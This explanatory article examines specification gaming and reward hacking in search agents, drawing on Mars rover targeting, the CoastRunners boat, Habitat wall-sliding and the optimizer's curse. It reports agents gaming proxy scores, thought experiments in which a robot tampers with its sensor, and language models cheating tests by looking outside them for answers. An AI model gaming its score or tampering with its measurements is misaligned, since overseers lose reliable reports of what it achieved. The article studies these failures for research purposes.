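# Specification gaming by agents that search with sensors

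## Searching by sensor: the goal, the cue and the score

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its actions by some rule. Many agents search by moving through a room, a building or a stretch of ground, measuring what is there, and using the measurements to decide where to go next. The designers' true objective is for the agent to find something valuable. This is usually hard to test directly, so they give the agent a proxy, a quantity that a sensor can measure and that tends to accompany what they want. The agent may then score well on the proxy without finding anything valuable. Some of these cases are simply sensor error. Others are specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome.

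### Three agents and one loop

A cleaning robot with a dirt sensor is a simple example of this pattern. As the robot rolls forward, the sensor detects particles coming off the floor, and the software turns that signal into a dirt score. The robot then either goes over the patch again or drives on, and the cycle repeats.

Rovers on Mars choose rocks in much the same way. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes AEGIS, the targeting program on NASA's Curiosity rover. The program takes a photograph, finds sharp edges in it and joins them into closed outlines, which it treats as rocks. It measures properties of each outline, such as brightness, shape and distance. It then discards rocks that are too small or beyond the seven-metre range of the rover's laser, ranks the rest by how closely they match values that scientists chose beforehand, and aims the laser at the top-ranked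 rock. A spectrometer, an instrument that splits radiation by energy to identify materials, analyses the glow from the vaporised spot. The Perseverance rover also uses AEGIS, and the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) lists rock size, shape and brightness among the criteria. AEGIS therefore ranks rocks by how they look, and the rover analyses a rock's chemistry only after the program has chosen it.

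A household robot looking for a named object has a harder job, because it must also decide when to stop. In the task that *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) describes, the robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar home and receives a category such as "chair" or "toilet". At each step it receives a colour image and a depth image, then moves 25 centimetres forward, turns 30 degrees, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within one metre of such an object, and fails if it stops elsewhere or doesn't stop within 500 steps. In *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which sets out how to evaluate such searches, the stop signal means only that the agent "believes" it has arrived. Mirghasemi and Taheri also warn in *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) that the end of a search does not by itself imply success, and in their evaluation people inspected each result to see whether the robot had the right object.

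### State, observation, action, policy, reward

The usual vocabulary for this loop comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives for each step or for a whole run. The state is everything about the world at one moment, including the dirt under the sofa and the chemistry inside every rock. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors report, with any errors they add. An action is anything the agent can do next, such as turning, driving on or taking another measurement, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose one.

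*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard loop, in which the environment supplies a state, the agent uses its policy to select an action and receives a reward, the state changes, and the cycle repeats. The book adds that real systems often do not observe the full state. A camera captures only what is in front of it, and even that view is noisy. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a subtler problem, called perceptual aliasing, with a maze where an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may require a different action. A sharper camera does not help if the doors really are alike.

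An agent in this position has to work from its history. Mirghasemi and Taheri write oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action, so that the history is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). Given a goal G, the policy π chooses

aₜ = π(G, hₜ).

The formula does not include the state. An ideal agent would use the history to calculate the probability of every possible state, then plan from those probabilities. Murphy calls that computation "wildly intractable" in an overview, so working systems approximate it.

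The reward has the same limitation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that in a physical machine the reward must be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, although theory usually treats it as supplied by the environment. If the designers compute it from observations, any two states of the world that produce the same observations earn the same reward, even if the difference matters to the people who wanted something found.

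### Programmed to a score, or trained on one

AEGIS is an agent programmed to maximise a score. Its designers wrote the ranking rule, the software applies that rule to each photograph, and a change in the settings changes the rover's choices at once. Where the score and the target differ, such an agent follows the score from the start. Its mistakes are limited to options that people wrote, though, and people can read the rule to find out what went wrong and add to it. Francis and Estlin mention separate checks that keep AEGIS from choosing a target on the rover itself, where the laser could do damage, or too near the sun, which could harm the instrument's telescope.

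An algorithm produces a trained agent's policy by running the agent through many trials and adjusting the policy to increase reward. The resulting policy may be a large neural network that is hard to interpret. Training can find a way of earning reward that the designers never imagined. It can also produce a policy that works only under the training conditions, even when the reward was right. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested for the second problem with a small grid in which the agent had to cross a lake of lava to reach a goal. After training, they shifted the crossing by one cell, so an agent that had only learned the old route would walk into the lava. They trained two well-known learning algorithms for a million steps on each of a set of such grids, and both struggled to get the best possible reward in tests of this type.

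Many machines combine the two designs. A programmed rover may contain a trained component that recognises minerals, and Mirghasemi and Taheri's household robot has a supervisor with hand-written rules that calls trained image and language models. Diagnosing a failure depends on knowing whether the score was used to choose among actions that people had listed or to shape the behaviour itself during training.

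### The ore rover

Suppose a mining company sends a rover across a field to find ore. The rover drives from rock to rock, holds a spectrometer against each one, and receives a score from the instrument. Between the ore and the score lies a chain with four links:

1. The target is ore in the rock, in a quantity worth mining.
2. The physical cue is the X-rays that the rock gives off when the instrument's beam strikes it. Atoms of each element emit X-rays at characteristic energies, so the metal in the ore has its own signature.
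3. The sensor reading is the number of X-rays that the detector counts near those energies in a few seconds.
4. The score is the number that the software computes from the reading. A programmed rover picks rocks by it, and a trained rover receives it as reward.

The company cares about the first link, while only the fourth enters the rover's decisions.

Perseverance carries a real counterpart. PIXL, an X-ray spectrometer at the end of the rover's arm, scans a patch of rock, typically 5 by 7 millimetres, at several thousand points, and decides at each point whether to stay longer. Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, explain how. Two detectors count X-rays for ten seconds. The software adds their counts together and reduces them to 22 numbers, most of which stand for the strength of one element's signal; the paper itself calls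 these numbers proxies. The software then compares them with a set of rules. Nearly every rule is a list of 22 weights, w, and if ψ stands for the 22 measured numbers, the rule triggers when

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β.

The left side measures how closely the pattern in the rock matches the pattern in the rule, and β is a threshold. When a rule triggers, PIXL typically measures the point for another 30 seconds. Quadrupling the counting time doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. The formula divides out the overall strength of the signal, so it responds to the proportions of the elements and not to the amount of any one of them. As a result, even a rule that works as designed will sometimes select a point with less of the mineral than its designers intended.

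### How the chain breaks

Noise can raise a reading even when no ore is present. An early PIXL rule for zirconium triggered on noise introduced by the software's background correction, and the team fixed this by turning off the correction for that element. Noise is a bigger problem if the ore rover measures a thousand rocks and returns to the one with the highest reading, because an upward error makes a rock more likely to be chosen.

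Look-alikes are harder to remove by averaging, because a second measurement repeats the error. Crystals in a rock can deflect PIXL's own X-rays into a detector and create a false peak where copper would show. Lawson and colleagues found high copper at four of 21 points where the copper rule made PIXL stay longer, and they traced most of the triggers to this effect. They could tell because the supposed copper peak had very different heights in the two detectors. The rover's software had already added the two detectors' readings together, so the rule could not use this difference to reject false positives (detections where no target is present). A misplaced beam has a similar effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, note that a spectrometer can carry out its command and still return data from an unintended target.

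A cue may also track the target in one place but not in another. The ore rover's designers might calibrate its score in a valley where a certain metal always accompanies the ore, then send it over a ridge where the same metal occurs in worthless rock. PIXL's carbonate rule had a mild version of this problem. The team wanted extra time on carbonates in the hope of finding trace elements. The rule detected carbonate correctly, but carbonate was nearly everywhere on the rocks that the rover scanned between its 847th and 921st Martian days, and the longer measurements did not change the results. On one of those rocks, the rule accounted for 40 of the 60 extra measurements. Lawson and colleagues suggest cutting back the rule in such terrain, much as the AEGIS team adjusts its settings when Curiosity drives onto new ground.

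The last kind of break is tampering, in which an agent raises its score by changing its sensor, the sensor's input or the reward channel instead of the thing measured. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the standard thought experiment, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. An ore rover could do the equivalent by smearing rich dust on its detector window, after which every rock would read as ore. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task, which is true in a sealed simulator but not in the physical world. PIXL's rules are safe from tampering because they can only lengthen a measurement or let the scan continue, but a rover with a free arm and a policy learned by trial and error has more opportunity to tamper.

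### Why designers use proxies anyway

Often nobody can score the rover on the ore itself, which would be the obvious remedy for so many weak points. One reason is that the instrument may be unable to detect the target. PIXL, for example, receives no characteristic X-rays from carbon, so even the scientists on Earth infer carbonate from other evidence. The rover's simpler rule identified only 68 of the 556 points that they classed as carbonate.

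The rarity of targets is a separate obstacle. In one PIXL scan, nine of 2,346 points held chromium-rich grains. An agent scored only on confirmed finds would receive zero almost everywhere and have no basis for choosing a direction, whereas a graded reading offers some guidance at every step.

Checking also takes time. A common PIXL scan has 2,337 points and takes about ten hours, and another 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours. The selective rules add 22.5 minutes. Asking people to choose targets is slow too. After Curiosity drives, pictures of its new surroundings reach Earth only shortly before the next day's planning, so without AEGIS the rover would make no precisely aimed measurements in the meantime. The ore company could drill and assay every rock, but it would then have little need for the rover.

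*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states that an agent can confirm the condition of the world only through imperfect perception. In principle, some reward computed from actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice, so designers settle for a partial measure.

Partial measures can work very well. PIXL's chromium rule caught 126 of the 128 points above its threshold, with 19 false positives among more than 13,000 points. But each extra measurement counts against a fixed allowance, whether or not it is useful. On the rock Dragon's Egg, the allowance of 45 extra measurements ran out at point 1,254. Simulations later showed that the zirconium rule would have triggered correctly at points 1,277, 1,526 and 2,044, which PIXL had measured for the ordinary ten seconds.

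## What counts as specification gaming

PIXL found no way to raise any score when it used up its allowance on Dragon's Egg, although the case might pass for specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition. The rules worked as written, but the scientists still missed measurements they would have wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues give a clearer example, in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The "specification" here includes the reward, the training environment and any extra rewards for partial progress, so a flaw in a simulator can be a flaw in the specification. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort cases by whether the reward was wrong or the environment left a loophole,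 because the two need different fixes. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment define the task together.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics by comparing policies in pairs. Let J_true(π) be the reward that policy π can expect under a "true reward", a number that measures the true objective, and let J_proxy(π) be the reward it can expect under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

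J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and an agent that raises its expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. Small changes in the owner's values can make a safe proxy hackable. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are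 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

A stochastic policy chooses its actions with certain probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally.

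The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. F_π(s, a) is the visit count, the number of times that policy π can expect to take action a in state s, usually with later visits counting for less. Two different rewards put different weights on the same visits, and an agent can trade one kind of visit for another. Suppose the ore rover's true reward is 1 for each ore-bearing rock and 0 for each look-alike, while its proxy pays 1 for ore and 0.1 for a look-alike. That proxy seems nearly right. But a rover with time to spare can give up one ore rock for eleven look-alikes, which changes the proxy by −1 + 1.1 = +0.1 and the true reward by −1. A better sensor that pays only 0.01 for a look-alike raises the price of the trade to 101 look-alikes and doesn't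 abolish it. If 101 is too many for one day, the rover can make the same trade in miniature by shifting its probabilities slightly.

Skalse and colleagues tried excluding policies that no sensible training would produce. In one case they kept only policies close to the best possible proxy reward, and in another only nearly deterministic policies. Neither restriction avoids the problem, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

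For any finite list of policies, by contrast, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, subject to a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. The theorem applies to the cleaning robot, which has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from. It also roughly applies to a programmed agent with a short menu of actions, whereas a trained network can vary its behaviour almost continuously. But the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the designers may well have picked a different one.

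A proxy can also be hackable without being hacked, because the definition covers what could happen, and a training run may never come near the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward. For example, a dishwashing score would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve it by accident.

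### Worse than where it started

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the label does little to separate a reasonable proxy from a foolish one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this complaint and propose a definition that starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward, with a correlation above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

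J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold, so a mediocre result does not automatically count as hacking.

In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few automated cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true objective is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, which is ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Its true reward was about −57,400, against −2,280 for the base policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, the true reward fell from about −72,600 to −599,000. The correlation between proxy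 and true reward had held only in situations that the base policy visited, and optimisation took the agent outside them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a penalty for straying from those situations.

Except when proxy scores tie, every case of hacking under this definition also gives a hackable pair in Skalse's sense, namely the base policy and the optimised one, but the reverse is not true. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the newer definition in its proofs, describes it as the less strict of the two. Under the newer definition, however, whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy. An agent can also exploit its score blatantly without counting as hacking, as long as it still does better than the base policy.

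### Failures that resemble gaming

Specification gaming is a property of a policy, so an error in a sensor reading does not count as gaming by itself. False copper peaks appear in PIXL's data whenever certain crystals deflect the beam, regardless of why the instrument was pointed at them. Both formal definitions compare expected rewards, so noise that adds the same amount on average to every policy's score cannot change how the policies rank. Sensor error creates an opportunity for gaming when one policy can gain more reward from it than another, for example if the ore rover learned to recognise the deflecting crystals and drove to them.

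An incompetent agent scores poorly even on the proxy. If a household robot searching for a chair wanders for 500 steps and never stops near one, it fails by both its proxy score and its owner's wishes, so we don't need a gap between the two to explain the failure.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from specification gaming, because in both the agent is competent and the outcome is wrong. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, define it as a failure in which an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but its goal does not, even though the training reward was correct. In their example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order moved around the same space, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that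 visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert and collected negative reward.

That negative reward helps distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. If the score stays high while the outcome is bad, the score is wrong. If a correct score falls and the agent carries on anyway, the agent has learned the wrong goal. The ore rover that leaves its valley and chases a worthless metal could be an example of either. If its designers scored it on the metal reading, it is gaming a proxy. If they scored it in training on laboratory assays of every rock, and it learned to follow the metal because metal and ore always occurred together during training, its goal has misgeneralised.

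Tampering needs no separate treatment at this stage, since Skalse and colleagues class it as a special case of reward hacking.

Finally, some unexpected solutions are good ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played a very unconventional move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win the game. David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the move was so strange that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to draw a line between them. The formal definitions can be used to draw one only if someone supplies the true reward. That is easy in Go, where winning is both the score and the goal, but for most searching agents the true reward is missing.

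### The boat that circled for points

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

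Under Skalse's definition, the points are a hackable proxy because circling in the lagoon earns more of them than finishing the race, even though the researchers wanted the boat to finish. Training produced the circling policy. This wasn't sensor error, since the game counted the targets correctly, or incompetence, since the boat was very good at hitting them. It also wasn't goal misgeneralisation, because the reward kept rising.

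Laidlaw's definition gives the same answer if the base policy is human play. People who race around the course hit targets on the way, so their points presumably rise with their progress, and OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had assumed this. The answer is doubtful if the base policy is a boat that steers at random, because such a boat would rarely finish a race and the circling boat could hardly do worse.

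The layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the lagoon had been missing or the targets had been in slightly different places. An engineer could not have predicted the result from the rule "points for targets" alone.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots learn to navigate three-dimensional scans of real buildings. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an agent that does better in Habitat also does better on a real robot. The task was simpler than looking for a chair, because the agent received the coordinates of its goal. It had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal, in at most 200 steps and with at most 40 collisions.

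The team trained nine navigation models, each for 500 million steps in simulation. The models differed in their simulator settings during training and in whether they used a colour camera, a depth camera or depth estimated from colour. The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts, and scanned each layout into Habitat to make a virtual copy. Every model drove five routes in each layout three times, both in the virtual copy and in the real room on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. Half of the 810 runs were in the real room, and these took about 40 hours.

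With the simulator set up essentially as in the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second measure, SPL, also takes the efficiency of the route into account. For a single run it is

SPL = S · l / max(p, l),

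where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the path taken. The correlation for SPL was higher, at 0.603, but nine of the 36 possible pairs of models changed places between simulation and reality.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a virtual robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games to keep control smooth. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through the wall. An agent could therefore press against an obstacle, slide around it and get credit for a shortcut that no real robot could take.

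Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted real-world results. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and cut the reversals from nine to five. The challenge settings already had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. *ObjectNav Revisited* reports that the organisers of the 2020 challenge switched it off too.

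These figures warrant some caution because nine models are few for a correlation, and the team used the same nine models both to choose the best of 22 settings and to report the result. The 0.18 figure is also low partly because simulated success rates cluster near 100 percent, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The evidence that the agents *learned* to cheat is also weaker than the paper's language implies. Only three of the nine models trained with sliding on, and the other six also gained from it when the test allowed it. The three do seem to have relied on it more. On a larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off cut their average SPL by 0.27, against 0.17 for the other six, though the three had also trained without movement error. On the real robot, the three averaged an SPL of 0.61 and the other six 0.55, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit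 sliding "fail disastrously in the real world".

Habitat is therefore harder to classify than the boat. It is gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because the simulator is part of the specification and the intended outcome was a route that a robot could follow. Skalse's definition compares two rewards in one world, but here one task runs in two worlds, simulated and real. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies a counterpart for this situation, "model exploitation", in which one policy beats another in the simulated world and loses to it in the real one. The reversals have this form. Of the models trained with sliding, the one with estimated depth beat the one with a depth camera by 0.80 to 0.70 in the simulated room, but lost to it by 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot. The same paper proves that a case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by constructing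 a suitable second reward. The false path lengths fit Skalse's definition even without that step, because a measure that followed the robot's actual track would be a different reward in the same simulator.

Under Laidlaw's definition, the models trained with sliding probably don't count as specification gaming. They performed no worse on the real robot than the models trained without sliding, if those are used as the base for comparison.

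### Does "gaming" imply intent?

Words such as "gaming", "hacking" and "cheating" normally describe people who know the rules and mean to get around them. Critics object that researchers who apply these words to machines assume a mental state they have not shown. *Position* (2026) argues that "intention" has no agreed formal definition in research on misaligned AI, although concepts such as deception and power-seeking depend on it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately holding an accurate picture of the facts, and that researchers who cannot establish both by experiment should be careful with the term.

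None of the definitions of gaming requires an agent to understand what its designers wanted. Skalse's and Laidlaw's formulas are written in terms of policies, rewards and visit counts, and a policy can satisfy them without representing the designers' wishes. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and made no progress towards the end of the game. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Even *ObjectNav Revisited*, which lists "intentionality" among its conditions for success, tests it only by whether the robot issues a stop command.

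Some researchers go further and defend the everyday vocabulary. *Trilemma* (2026) appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. Someone who guesses the goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half much better, without claiming anything about what the system experiences.

Language models provide at least some evidence to argue over, because they write out reasoning before they act. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game before breaking them, and finds that a model that has cheated once almost always does so again. *Trilemma* is more cautious about such evidence, because the written reasoning fluctuates and often leaves it unclear whether a model held a given belief at a given moment. In July, OpenAI (2026)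 disclosed that models under test had looked outside the test for the answer to an exercise. Raj, in *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried*, called this specification gaming but found no evidence that the system had formed intentions of its own.

The term "reward hacking" is awkward for an agent that is not being rewarded. The online discussion *confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes a caution from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, so cheating there is evidence of what it learned in training. The nine Habitat models likewise received no reward during their laboratory tests, because their training had already ended. "Specification gaming" avoids this problem because an agent can game a specification whether or not it is being rewarded at the time.

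The definitions depend on the designers' intent rather than the agent's. We can say that the boat gamed its score only because we know the researchers wanted it to finish the race, a goal they had not written down anywhere the agent could use it.

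## Why choosing the highest reading selects sensor error

Sensor error can lead an agent to choose a poor site without any tampering. Picking the highest of many readings favours sites with upward errors as well as rich sites, so the reading at the chosen site tends to overstate what is there, even if the sensor's errors average zero.

### A thousand rocks

Let V be the true value of a rock to the ore company, X the sensor's error and M the reading, so that M = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so an average rock has a value of 0. The variances add, so the readings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

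The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The rover's best reading therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. For normal distributions, the average value of a rock with reading m is

E[V | M = m] = h·m, where h = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

and σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of value and error. Here h is one half, because value and error vary equally and so contribute equally to any high reading. The true value at the chosen rock averages about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

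| Rocks measured | Best reading | True value there | Overstatement | Richest rock in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A wider search finds better rocks, so the company should still want one. But as the search widens, the highest reading also overstates the chosen rock's quality by more, so a manager who budgets on that reading will be more disappointed after searching a thousand rocks than after searching ten.

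### The optimizer's curse and the oil leases

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

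The effect does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Let c be the chosen rock, which has the highest reading, and b the rock that is truly best. Then

M_c − V_c ≥ M_c − V_b ≥ M_b − V_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the higher reading. The last term is the error at b, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which rock b is. The error at the chosen rock therefore averages zero or more.

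The overstatement shrinks when the options really differ, because errors then change the choice less often, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If drift makes the rover's detector read 0.5 too high on every rock, the ranking stays the same.

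Oil companies had met the same problem decades earlier. Thaler (1988) credits its discovery to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. Several companies estimate the oil under a tract of land, and the highest bidder wins the lease. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner tends to be a company that guessed too high. The engineers called this the winner's curse. The rover compares estimates of many sites rather than many estimates of one site, but picking the maximum favours high errors in both cases.

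In one sale of drilling rights in Alaska, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-place bids to only $370 million, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*. The engineers calculated that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five of the leases they sought. These figures show how widely the bids differed, but not whether the winners lost money, which depends on how much oil they found.

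### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives an average value for each option in light of its reading, called the posterior mean. If the prior has mean μ, the normal case gives

E[V | M = m] = μ + h(m − μ).

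The correction moves every reading towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the sensor is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the chosen option's true value no longer falls short of its corrected reading on average.

In the thousand-rock search, the correction halves every reading and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rover drives to the same rock, although the company now expects 2.3 from it and can decide against digging if digging costs 3. The ranking can change only if the rocks differ in their noise or their prior. Take three rocks:

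- Rock A has a reading of 4.6, an error variance of 1 and a prior mean of 0. Its posterior mean is 2.3.
- Rock B has a reading of 3.0, but the rover measured it for longer and its error variance is only 0.25. Here h is 0.8, so the posterior mean is 2.4.
- Rock C has a reading of 4.0 and an error variance of 1, but it lies in a valley where the average rock is worth 1. Its posterior mean is 1 + ½(4 − 1) = 2.5.

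A has the highest raw reading, but C has the highest posterior mean, followed by B. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but large random errors give them labels from 36 to 60, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

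The correction's weak point is the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. If the rocks' true values have a variance of 0.25 instead of the 1 the company believes, the best of 1,000 readings averages 3.6. The rover corrects this to 1.8, but the true value averages only 0.7. If the rover knew how noisy its sensor was, it could detect this mistake, because the thousand readings would vary less than the prior implies. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) covers large-scale online experiments, where priors estimated from past data have done well in some settings. It warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection.

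A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen rock again. The new error didn't affect the choice, so the second reading averages 2.3. Remeasuring doesn't help with errors that repeat, such as PIXL's false copper peaks.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. The models scored each rewrite on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set held 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it held 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

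Shrinkage helped less with the search itself. Hu and Tang tried a rule that accepted a rewrite only if its posterior mean gain was positive, but over whole runs it did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. They suggest that reusing the same questions already makes the simpler rule strict, because a version that scored well partly by luck keeps that score and every later version has to beat it. They call this possible mechanism lock-in. It would also affect a rover that compares each new rock with the best reading so far, causing it to reject some better rocks along with the worse ones.

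### When errors have heavier tails than values

With normal errors, a reading twice as high means a value twice as high on average. This relationship depends on the distributions' tails, or how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large draws are uncommon but not extremely rare.

For a value with a normal distribution of variance 1 and an independent error of any shape,

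E[V | M = m] = −d/dm ln p(m),

where p is the probability density of the readings. With normal errors of variance 1, ln p(m) is −m²/4 plus a constant, which gives the familiar m/2. Now suppose that the density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size. Large readings then thin out at the same rate, and the formula gives roughly 4/m. A reading of 10 indicates a value of about 0.4, where normal errors would have implied 5, and a reading of 20 indicates only 0.2. The highest readings come from rocks that are nearly average.

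*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that, if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value among sites with readings above a threshold t returns to the average of all sites as t grows. This happens because, under heavy tails, a very high reading is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large error combined with a large value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without bound. Whether the error's tail is heavy or light also determines whether a KL penalty, which penalizes an agent for straying from a trusted policy, can guarantee good results.

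A physical detector has a finite range, so its errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed curve fits it over a wide enough range. Ordinary counting noise in an X-ray detector is close to normally distributed when the counts are large. Deflections and faults are more worrying because they can add rare, large errors.

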